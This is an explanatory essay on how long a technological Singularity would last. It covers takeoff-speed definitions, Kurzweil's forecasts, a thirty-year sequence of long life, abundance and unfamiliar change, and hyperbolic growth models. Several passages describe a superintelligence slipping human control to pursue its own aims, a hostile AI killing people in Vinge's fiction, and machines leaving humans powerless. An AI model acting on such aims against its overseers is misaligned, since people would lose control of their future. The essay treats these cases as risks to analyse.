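# How long a Singularity would last: a short event or an explosion over decades

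## What is being timed

A technological Singularity is a period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes faster than unaided people can follow. Writers on the subject usually expect artificial intelligence (AI) to supply that intelligence, and they usually argue about whether and when the period will start. Estimates of how long it would last range from a few days to several decades, partly because people choose different start and end points.

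The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property, and from physics, where it is a point where the usual rules stop applying. Nothing has to become infinite at a singularity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) collected nine meanings of the term from the literature, and the one in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time had few defenders, if any.

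### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. As Ulam recalled it, the remark was about technology in general and included no thinking machines and no estimate of time.

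I. J. Good, a British mathematician, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The process of machines repeatedly designing better machines is now called recursive self-improvement.

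Good's argument leaves open how long each round of redesign would take and whether each improvement would be harder to find than the one before. A round might take an afternoon if it needs only new software, or years if it needs a new kind of chip and a factory to make it. Much of the later dispute about how long a Singularity would last is about these two questions.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word popular. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both Ulam and Good and names four routes to an intellect greater than human: a computer that wakes up, a large network that wakes up, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical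 riches that people would never properly absorb.

The abstract of Vinge's essay begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years are the time until the event. Vinge was speaking in March 1993, and he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that the event itself might sweep away the old rules "in the blink of an eye", and he asked what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards.

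A forecast that the Singularity will *last* thirty years needs different evidence from a forecast of when it will arrive, and either could be true without the other. Vinge did not claim that it would last thirty years. Superhuman intelligence might arrive in 2029 and transform the world over three decades, or it might arrive in 2090 and do so within a week.

Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) addressed the length directly in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the whole transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to the transformed world that follows. He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, but hoped for a soft one, because a hard takeoff would be so abrupt that it would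 resemble a natural disaster more than a social change. He added that in a soft takeoff people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. People already disagree about whether the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and a month later the founders of the payments company Stripe dated its start to 1 January 2026. Many other people would say that it has not started.

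### Three claims inside one word

Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing, in 1998, that the word "Singularity" covers three main ideas. The first is change so rapid that the curve of progress looks almost vertical. The second is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than humanity together, at nearly all intellectual work. The third is unpredictability, meaning that nobody before the Singularity can know what will come after it.

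Vinge seemed to hold all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about it. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another. He doubted the third idea. He thought, for instance, that one could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

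Only rapid change is directly about time, and "rapid" depends on the timescale. Sandberg points out that writers have called the Singularity fast or slow on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives and history, and that they disagree about whether it is an event or a process. An event can be given a single date, but measuring the length of a process requires a beginning and an end.

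### Rival measures of takeoff

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time, starting with a roughly human-level system and ending with one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing usages, explains why he cares about the speed: over decades, governments and other institutions could react and people could test each more powerful system before building the next, but over hours they could do neither. Many writers now also call a takeoff that lasts months "fast". The scale's weakness is in its start and end points. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says the criteria for deciding that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

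Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that does not require deciding when a machine has become human-level. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Otherwise the takeoff is fast, unless output never doubles within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* classes as no takeoff.

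The same survey describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of the world's economic activity. He would allow the time axis to show "economic time", which adjusts for growth, instead of calendar time. A year in which output doubles would then count for as much as twenty-three years at today's growth rate of about 3 per cent.

The futurist David Wood includes a time limit in his definition of the Singularity. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* he defines it as a radical break in human history that is triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee, and lasts "at most, perhaps a decade" once it starts. This definition rules out a thirty-year Singularity, but it isn't evidence about how long the changes will take. Someone who expects thirty years of upheaval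 could accept Wood's definition and apply the term only to the last ten, after machines have overtaken people.

### Why "slow" is still very fast

Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history by a wide margin. World output at present doubles in a little over twenty years. To double in four it has to grow by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, and the test requires only that this happen once before growth reaches 100 per cent. Output could double over four years, double again in the fifth, and stand at four times its starting level, and the test would still classify the episode as slow. Christiano expected the gap between AI that brings growth of about 50 per cent a year and AI that brings 100 per cent to be a matter of years, rather than months or decades. What he meant to deny was that the strongest AI would burst into a world that weaker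 AI had left much as it was. (Whether one system could jump ahead like that is a separate argument.)

Slow, steady progress in the technology can also count as a fast takeoff under the test, which measures output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI grows faster than everything else for years but remains too small a part of the economy to matter until just before it takes over. A reply to the post works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is held at 1 for simplicity, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from 1/81 to 1 and the total from about 1.01 to 2, which is almost a doubling. A little ordinary growth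 in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from 1/8 of human output to 10/8, which takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. The total rose by only about an eighth in the four preceding years, so this takeoff counts as fast under the test, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve throughout.

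"Gradual" has caused similar confusion. It often refers to a takeoff that lasts years to decades, but in ordinary speech it means a change without jumps, which can still be short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI went from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and became significantly superhuman within another year.

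A smooth takeoff may even be shorter than a sudden one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that when progress is smooth, each generation of AI already helps develop the next, whereas a sudden breakthrough suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. The post presents this as a weakly held expectation.

A comment beneath the post gives a clearer illustration. Suppose that training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, and training the first AI that transforms the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Reaching either figure might take a long time, but the larger is only about three times the smaller. A developer whose computing power grew smoothly, slightly more than tripling each year, would therefore cross the gap in a year, so the takeoff would be short even if the wait for it was long. In theory, a takeoff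 could also be long but uneven, since three sudden breakthroughs fifteen years apart would spread it over thirty years.

Another commenter observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a starting point, an end point and the length of time between them. That is the safest practice, though it doesn't settle what should be timed.

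### Three clocks

At least three things could be timed: AI capability in the laboratory, the output of the whole economy, and change in ordinary lives, such as what people do all day, how long they stay healthy and what they can afford. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to affect society measurably. (Language models drafted most of the paper's text, which the human authors directed and checked.) They note that computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. Two people can therefore both be right if one predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, by 2030 and the other predicts no major effect on jobs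 until 2045.

The gaps between the stages have been long in the past. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after firms first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues caution against applying that figure to AI. Software spreads through existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own adoption.

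In the following invented history, the three clocks measure different durations, though all start on the day a laboratory's system first matches the best human researchers.

| Year | In the laboratory | World output | An ordinary household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI reaches human level | Grows 3% a year | Reads about it |
| 1 | AI far exceeds all of humanity combined | Still grows 3% | Has a much better assistant |
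| 5 to 8 | | Doubles over these four years | Changes jobs; waits for new medicines to finish their trials |
| 12 | | Doubles within the year | Gets its first robot, if it lives in a rich country |
| 25 | | | Has the new medicine, the robots and an income without a job, in most of the world |

The change takes one year in the laboratory, twelve in the economy and twenty-five in the household. On Bostrom's scale, which ends at superintelligence, this is a moderate takeoff. It is a slow one by Christiano's test, because world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Whether it falls within the decade allowed by Wood's definition depends on what "the change" includes, since the laboratory's part fits within that limit but the household's exceeds it by fifteen years.

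The economic speed-up and the rise in AI capability may also start at different times. Christiano expected the economy to be growing very fast before the most powerful AI existed. A commenter on the "terrible term" post expected, with less than full confidence, that if AI improved itself through software alone, economic growth would not reach 25 per cent a year until AI was already very superhuman.

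The claim that a Singularity would take about thirty years, with long life first, abundance next and unfamiliar change last, concerns the third clock. It could still be true even if a laboratory went from AGI to superintelligence in a single year.

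## The thirty-year sequence: long life, abundance, then unfamiliar change

In its strongest form, the thirty-year claim describes three stages of change in ordinary lives. AI first takes over most research and design. Medicine begins to hold back ageing itself instead of treating one disease at a time, and machines make most of what people want at almost no cost, which is known as post-scarcity. Society then reorganises, because pensions, careers, inheritance and much else assume that people grow old, die and work for a living. Finally, minds and aims change. People alter their own brains, or live among artificial minds with their own purposes, until someone from the beginning could no longer follow what was happening or see why anybody wanted it. The whole sequence takes about thirty years, so a healthy person of forty could live through all of it.

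The claim seems to have no single author or standard statement, though several people hold parts of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, treats the Singularity as a period, not an instant. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) asks how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity". Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* argues that people will probably be able to spread throughout the galaxy one day, which is a possible endpoint for the sequence. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works at Google, comes closest to giving a full sequence with dates.

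### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects material abundance to come first. He expects people then to address the body's frailties, defeat ageing, and augment their brains, which brings about the Singularity around 2045. The thirty years in the chapter title "The Next Thirty Years in Health and Well-Being" refer to his forecast for medicine, not the length of a Singularity.

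Kurzweil's own summary of the book, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, gives more dates. He predicts that AI will pass human level by 2029. Between 2029 and 2035, he expects people who look after their health to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. At present, he says, such people get back about four months a year. He predicts that in the late 2030s robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 human intelligence will have grown a millionfold. Unlike the book, the summary puts long life slightly before abundance, but this matters little to the thirty-year claim, which puts both in the same stage.

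Kurzweil's main dates have barely changed in 25 years. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) and *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, already gave much the same dates for AI. His latest forecast for ageing, quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, falls in the middle of his earlier range.

| Year of forecast | Human-level AI | Longevity escape velocity | Abundance | Singularity |
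|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 2030 | | Virtually any physical product by 2030 | Shortly before 2050 |
| 2005 | End of the 2020s | | Almost any physical product in the 2020s | About 2045 |
| 2024 | 2029 | 2029 to 2035 | All energy from renewable sources by the early 2030s | 2045 |
| 2026 | | 2032 | | |

On this schedule, the Singularity comes sixteen years after human-level AI, about half the claimed thirty years. The period is nearly twenty-five years if it starts in the early 2020s, when Kurzweil thinks the curve of progress began to steepen sharply. His schedule therefore supports the claimed order of events better than the claimed length.

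His medical forecasts matter most here because the claim puts medicine first, but his record also looks weakest in medicine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. It also cites his 2009 forecast that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not seem to have happened. The devices he expected in the 2020s, which would make almost any product, do not exist yet either.

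At an early stage, "much longer lives" could appear as a fall in death rates among the old, since nobody now under 120 can turn 150 within thirty years. Kurzweil would consider ageing solved when the risk of dying no longer rises with age. Someone whose risk stayed at one in a thousand a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, could expect to live about another thousand years. That makes some sense of a claim from the book, highlighted by Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), that the first person to reach 1,000 may already be alive. But life expectancy is an average, and as Kurzweil told Science Friday in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a person of twenty with many decades of life expectancy could die in an accident tomorrow.

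### A longer version in fiction

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, written as linked stories between 1998 and 2003, spreads a similar sequence over most of a century, with roughly a decade between each of its nine chapters. The technology of the first chapter is mostly within reach today. By the fifth, at what the narrator calls "the moment of maximum change", machines have taken Mercury apart to build computers, and ten billion people live with swarms of software thinking alongside them. Nearly half of those people were born before 2000. Later, about two billion mostly unmodified people live in the wreckage, with little idea of what is happening inside the machine civilisation around them.

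The novel is a useful picture of what living through a long Singularity could be like, but it isn't evidence that one is likely. A novelist who wants to keep human characters to the end of the story has a good reason to make the change slow.

### Why long life and abundance might come first

People already want to be healthy and to have more things. They know what success would look like, and patients, insurers and governments already pay for progress towards it. There is no similar demand for a new kind of mind. That demand would have to develop, and the early gains in health and abundance might produce it. Kurzweil expects that once people no longer compete to meet their physical needs, "our main struggle will be for purpose and meaning". Someone with no job and perhaps two centuries ahead of her might consider altering her brain for reasons that would never occur to a fifty-year-old nurse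 with a mortgage. She might then want further changes that she would not have chosen, or even understood, before the first one.

Medicine could also lead to brain enhancement. In 2001 Kurzweil pointed to implants for Parkinson's disease and deafness, and expected healthy people to eventually adopt similar devices. Treatments would probably come before enhancements, because patients with a serious illness will accept risks that healthy people refuse. The brain robots he expects in the late 2030s would also draw on much of the same knowledge as treatments for ageing.

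However, I. J. Good's first superhuman machine could arrive before any of this, and the argument from existing wants is weaker than it looks, because people have always wanted to stop ageing and have not yet managed it. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity's Time in the Sun* (2009), written by an advocate of life extension, lists other large projects that have been possible for decades but never happened, such as colonising the oceans and irrigating the Sahara. It argues that radical life extension would come only if enough people understood that it was possible and a large research community grew up around it.

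Companies and governments also want more capable AI, and they have money to spend on it. Clark describes them as locked in commercial and geopolitical competition. If existing demand determines what comes first, both cures and strange minds may arrive early.

### Why 2045 and not 2030?

Kurzweil derived 2045 from an estimate of computing power, which AI Impacts reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He put the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s, a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend at least 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is enough for a billion thousand-dollar machines, so each year's new computers would have a total capacity of 10²⁶, equal to that of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, a single thousand-dollar machine would have that capacity,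 and each year's production would have a billion times as much.

AI Impacts asks why the events of the early 2030s would not already be the disruption. Kurzweil answered that they would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough, but he gave no clear reason why a factor of one should leave the world recognisable and a factor of a billion should not. AI Impacts suggests that the billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive ought to have happened. Nautilus reached a similar view from the 2024 book, writing that if Kurzweil is even remotely right, society will be totally unrecognisable within ten years, which is well before 2045.

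A billion-fold increase takes thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and 2045, the computing power that a dollar buys would have to double about every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the doublings to keep getting faster. In 2024 he gave the doubling time as about sixteen months, and at that rate thirty doublings take forty years. Larger budgets for computers could make up some of the difference. He has kept the date but reduced the size of the change. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold", whereas in his 2024 book he says they will extend their minds many millions-fold.

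Someone who believes the thirty-year claim can accept AI Impacts' objection. If the computers produced each year from the early 2030s equal all of humanity, then the Singularity has begun by that point, and 2045 falls within it. This reading fits well with Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity as "a future period" and his view then that the transition had already started. In 2024, however, he called it an event.

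He has also suggested that how disruptive the change seems would depend on the observer. In 2005 he wrote that the changes would seem to rupture history, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. But in 2001 he had said that people who stayed biological "really won't notice it", because the machines would look to them like "transcendent servants" who met every need. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he meant that such people would live comfortably while nearly everything important happened out of their sight. This change would be unfamiliar but gentle, and it could begin long before 2045.

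### Strange minds before cures

People who expect a fast takeoff would reverse the sequence. *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates Good's argument with invented numbers. Suppose people take thirty years to build the first AGI and would need another sixty to build a better one. The first machine might do those sixty years of work in a year, or even in a few days, and its successor would be faster still. A trial that has to follow patients for ten years can't be shortened in the same way. Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year would be like a millennium. For them, waiting for the trial's result would be like waiting ten thousand years.

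Parts of Kurzweil's own account also suggest that strange new minds would come before the cures. According to a review by JD Supra, he expects a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best human experts in every field, after which it becomes profoundly superhuman. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s and thereby make dramatic new treatments possible. Kurzweil plays down the strangeness by describing AI as an extension of people rather than a competitor. Yet he expects AI to pass human level by 2029 and the brain robots to arrive only in the late 2030s, so for most of a decade the stronger minds would not be connected to anyone's brain.

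Fiction has both orders. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, people exploring an ancient alien archive accidentally wake a hostile AI, which makes itself superintelligent and kills them. In *Accelerando*, superintelligence arrives much later, after people have begun to move their minds into computers and after machines have started turning planets into hardware. Much of the disagreement about the order is about whether superintelligence mainly needs a clever program or an enormous amount of equipment.

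A defender of the thirty-year claim can reply that it is about ordinary lives. A superintelligence that designs proteins need not make life outside the data centre strange, and most people would know the system only through cheaper power and better drugs. This reply depends on Good's condition of docility, since it succeeds only if someone can direct the superintelligence towards medicine and keep it from pursuing aims of its own. People would then have to bring about this order of events, because the technology alone would not ensure it.

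AI is currently well ahead of medicine for ageing. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports Kurzweil's latest forecast and the doubts about it. It describes most of the relevant research as cell studies, animal trials or preliminary work in people, often directed at particular diseases of old age. The first human trials of partial cellular reprogramming, a technique meant to return cells to a younger state, were due in 2026 and concern nerve damage in the eye. Kurzweil responds to the delay by predicting that researchers will be testing treatments on "simulated humans" by 2030. If that works, cures might still arrive soon after the AI systems that design them.

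### Death or powerlessness on the way

The thirty-year claim also assumes that people survive to enjoy the long lives. Kurzweil is an optimist, but he writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of the coming decades, "our very survival is in question". He names engineered pandemics and runaway self-replicating machines among the dangers. Stross is gloomier. The people in his novel *Accelerando* have decades to adapt, but he has explained that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and that the human "survivors" in the final chapter are simulations an AI is running for its own reasons.

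Such a catastrophe would not necessarily shorten the Singularity. If everyone died in the fifth year, the machines could go on transforming the world for another twenty-five. The claim would still be false despite getting the length right, because nobody would have received the long life and abundance it predicts.

People could also survive but lose all control over what happens to them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that workers today can withdraw their labour if the offer is too low, but once AI can do everything they do, nothing would stop the system from halving someone's basic income because of their politics. Elections and courts could still prevent this, but only as long as the people or machines with power obey them.

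Kurzweil's picture of the transcendent servants contains a possible reply. He says that meeting all the needs of biological humanity would take a very tiny fraction of the machines' mental output, so they could easily be generous. But this protects people only if the machines are well disposed towards them or someone has made the machines obedient. People who barely notice what their servants are doing would also find it hard to object.

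A better reply is that during a slow start, while employers still need workers, people could use their votes and labour to secure part-ownership of the machines, legal rights, and a decision about who may change what. They would have to do this early, because their bargaining power would fall as the machines improved.

### What the sequence needs

The thirty-year claim depends on a long early phase, perhaps ten or fifteen years, in which AI transforms research but people can still understand and direct most of what it does. AI might improve slowly enough to allow this, or people might hold back its most powerful uses. A superintelligence that appeared within a year and began to act on its own aims would end the phase almost at once.

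Medicine and production would have to improve during those years, and for more than a few rich customers. If treatments for ageing came in year twenty-five, a Singularity might still last thirty years, but it would not have begun with long life. The new minds and aims would also have to appear by about year thirty. If people were healthy and prosperous but had no wish to change themselves, and kept their machines in check, the world might remain familiar for a century.

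Throughout this sequence, people have to survive and keep some say in what happens, including in the middle years, when work has lost most of its value and new arrangements have not yet settled.

These conditions conflict. AI that could defeat ageing within ten years could probably also design its own successors, which could cut the long early phase short. AI too weak to design its successors would leave plenty of time but might not produce the cures. The sequence is easiest to imagine if people have very capable AI but restrict it for a decade or more, using it for drugs, energy and factories while delaying its work on stronger minds.

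## How the shape of growth sets its length

The thirty-year claim requires a long early phase, which could happen even if nobody holds progress back. A process that starts slowly and keeps speeding up spends most of its time near the beginning, and exactly how much depends on the shape of its growth.

Four shapes of growth come up in arguments about the Singularity. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) never changes. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 per cent a year and doubles in about 70 years. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A quantity might double ten times in its first decade, twenty times in its second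 and forty times in its third. Hyperbolic growth eventually outruns even doubly exponential growth, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, and the times add up to a finite total. At the end of that time, the curve is vertical and the quantity is mathematically infinite.

### Thirty years in halving steps

Suppose world output first doubles in 15 years, about the pace of the industrial era on one reading of economic history, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

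| Doubling | Time it takes | When it ends | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15 years | Year 15 | 2 |
| 2nd | 7.5 years | Year 22.5 | 4 |
| 3rd | 3.75 years | Year 26.25 | 8 |
| 4th | 22.5 months | Year 28.1 | 16 |
| 5th | 11 months | Year 29.1 | 32 |
| 10th | 11 days | 11 days before year 30 | About a thousand |
| 20th | 15 minutes | 15 minutes before year 30 | About a million |
| 30th | Under a second | Under a second before year 30 | About a billion |

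If the doublings continued forever, these times would add up to exactly 30 years, with the first doubling taking 15. All growth beyond 16-fold would happen in the last two years, and all growth beyond a thousand-fold in the last eleven days.

The change therefore lasts thirty years if we count from the first doubling, but less than two if we count from when output has risen sixteen-fold. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test because the four-year doubling ends in year 26, before the first one-year doubling in year 29.

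The length also depends on the chosen starting point, because a hyperbola has a definite end but no natural beginning. If the same pattern held earlier, the previous doubling took 30 years, and a historian who began there would say the whole process lasted 60 years.

If the first doubling takes time D and each later doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, the total time is S = D + qD + q²D + …. Multiplying this sum by q removes its first term, so qS = S − D, which gives S = D/(1 − q). With D at 15 years and q at a half, the total is 30 years. With the same D, it would be 20 years if q were a quarter, 60 if q were three-quarters, and 150 if q were nine-tenths. When q reaches 1, the doubling time stops falling, the sum has no limit, and the growth is ordinary exponential growth.

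A first doubling of 3 years with q at 0.9 also gives thirty years, but they would be very different to live through. Output would rise sixteen-fold in about ten years, a thousand-fold in under twenty, and more than fifty-million-fold with two years still to go. This version has no long quiet phase in which medicine could catch up.

If output instead doubles every year, it grows about a thousand-fold each decade and about a billion-fold in thirty years. The halving series completes the same billion-fold rise just before it ends. Steady exponential growth has no such end point, so how long it lasted depends on the start and end dates someone chooses.

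### The returns parameter

Researchers usually write the feedback in AI development as a differential equation, which links how fast something grows to how much of it there already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is how strongly the current level of AI speeds its own growth. Growth is linear if r is 0, exponential if r is 1, and faster than linear but slower than exponential if r is between 0 and 1. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

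The returns parameter r also determines q. Doubling A multiplies the speed at which it grows by 2^r, but the next doubling has to add twice as much, so it takes q = 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The thirty-year table above, where q is one half, is the case r = 2.

To find the date at which the curve becomes vertical, add up the time that every small gain takes. At level A, a gain of dA takes dA/(kA^r). If r is above 1, the sum of these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is finite, and equals A₀^(1−r)/((r − 1)k). The initial growth rate g is the initial speed divided by the initial level, or kA₀^(r−1), so the result simplifies to:

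blow-up time = 1/((r − 1)g)

In the thirty-year example, g is one-thirtieth, or 3.3 per cent a year. That is close to the world's current growth rate, so the first years of such a Singularity could look like ordinary economic life. Output would take 21 years to double at a constant 3.3 per cent, but acceleration shortens this to 15. Growth would reach about 6.7 per cent by year 15 and 20 per cent by year 25.

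In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the same equation and found that an exponent closer to 1 delays the point where growth becomes vertical but never removes it. He had been surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

In the next table, A starts at a growth rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant. The table lists the blow-up time and the time A takes to rise by three different amounts.

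| r | Blow-up time | Thousand-fold | Million-fold | Billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | 14 years | 43 years | 100 years |
| 1 | Never | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 1.05 | 29 years | 8 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| 1.1 | 14 years | 7 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 years | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

Raising r from 1.05 to 1.5 cuts the blow-up time from about 29 years to about 3. But 29 years is a misleading estimate of how long the growth would last, because A has already risen a million-fold by year 14, and the second half of the period happens only if A can keep rising far beyond that. When r is close to 1, growth will probably reach a limit long before the blow-up date, so it is more useful to ask how large a rise is possible.

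The threshold at r = 1 also makes a dramatic difference only for rises much larger than a thousand-fold. A thousand-fold rise takes 14 years with an r of 0.9 and 8 years with an r of 1.05, even though only the second ever leads to a blow-up.

### Why AI might speed its own growth

The simplest models give r = 2. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. Their speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square, which makes the growth hyperbolic instead of exponential.

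Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had already built a similar model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985). In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years, then every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. How soon the model reaches infinity depends on spending. It takes 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A hundred-fold cut in spending therefore lengthens the process less than five-fold, because falling prices soon offset much of the cut.

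Both models leave out two ordinary difficulties of research, which the economist Charles Jones included in an equation of 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once usually make less than twice the progress. β is above zero to allow for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent on A is therefore below 1, so a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth in technology. In Jones's account, a growing population of researchers has kept progress going.

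AI could supply that growing population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step, which several recent models share. Let C be the computing power available, and let A now measure how much research labour each unit of computing power supplies. The workforce is then C multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, C is constant, and the equation has the standard form with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.1, and a million-fold rise takes 11 years in the table above. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.9 and the same rise takes 43 years.

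Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that this models a labour explosion, because A measures how cheaply AI can do research, not how clever it is. AIs doing research could also work on making their successors cleverer, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

Published values of r need some care, because researchers use two conventions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the returns as a ratio: how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simple case above, the ratio is λ/β. It crosses 1 at exactly the same point as the exponent, but elsewhere the two numbers differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 while the exponent is 1.1, and a reader who put 1.2 into the blow-up formula would get half the correct time. With λ at 0.06 and β at 0.05 the ratio is still 1.2, but the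 exponent is only 1.01 and the correct time is ten times longer again. A ratio on its own therefore shows whether growth would accelerate but not how long the acceleration would take. (Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.)

### Can a real quantity become infinite?

In his Princeton CITP post, Felten objected that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disputed the second point in a comment, noting that the human population's growth rate rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 per cent. He accepted that growth rates can't keep rising for ever, and asked instead whether an economy could grow at 10 or 100 per cent a year before it meets its limits. He thought most people would call that a singularity.

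Population is also the best-known case of a hyperbolic forecast that failed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so a larger population might be better able to support its own growth. The curve they fitted had an exponent of about 2, almost the same as in the thirty-year table, and typically missed the data by about 7 per cent. On that curve, population became infinite on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

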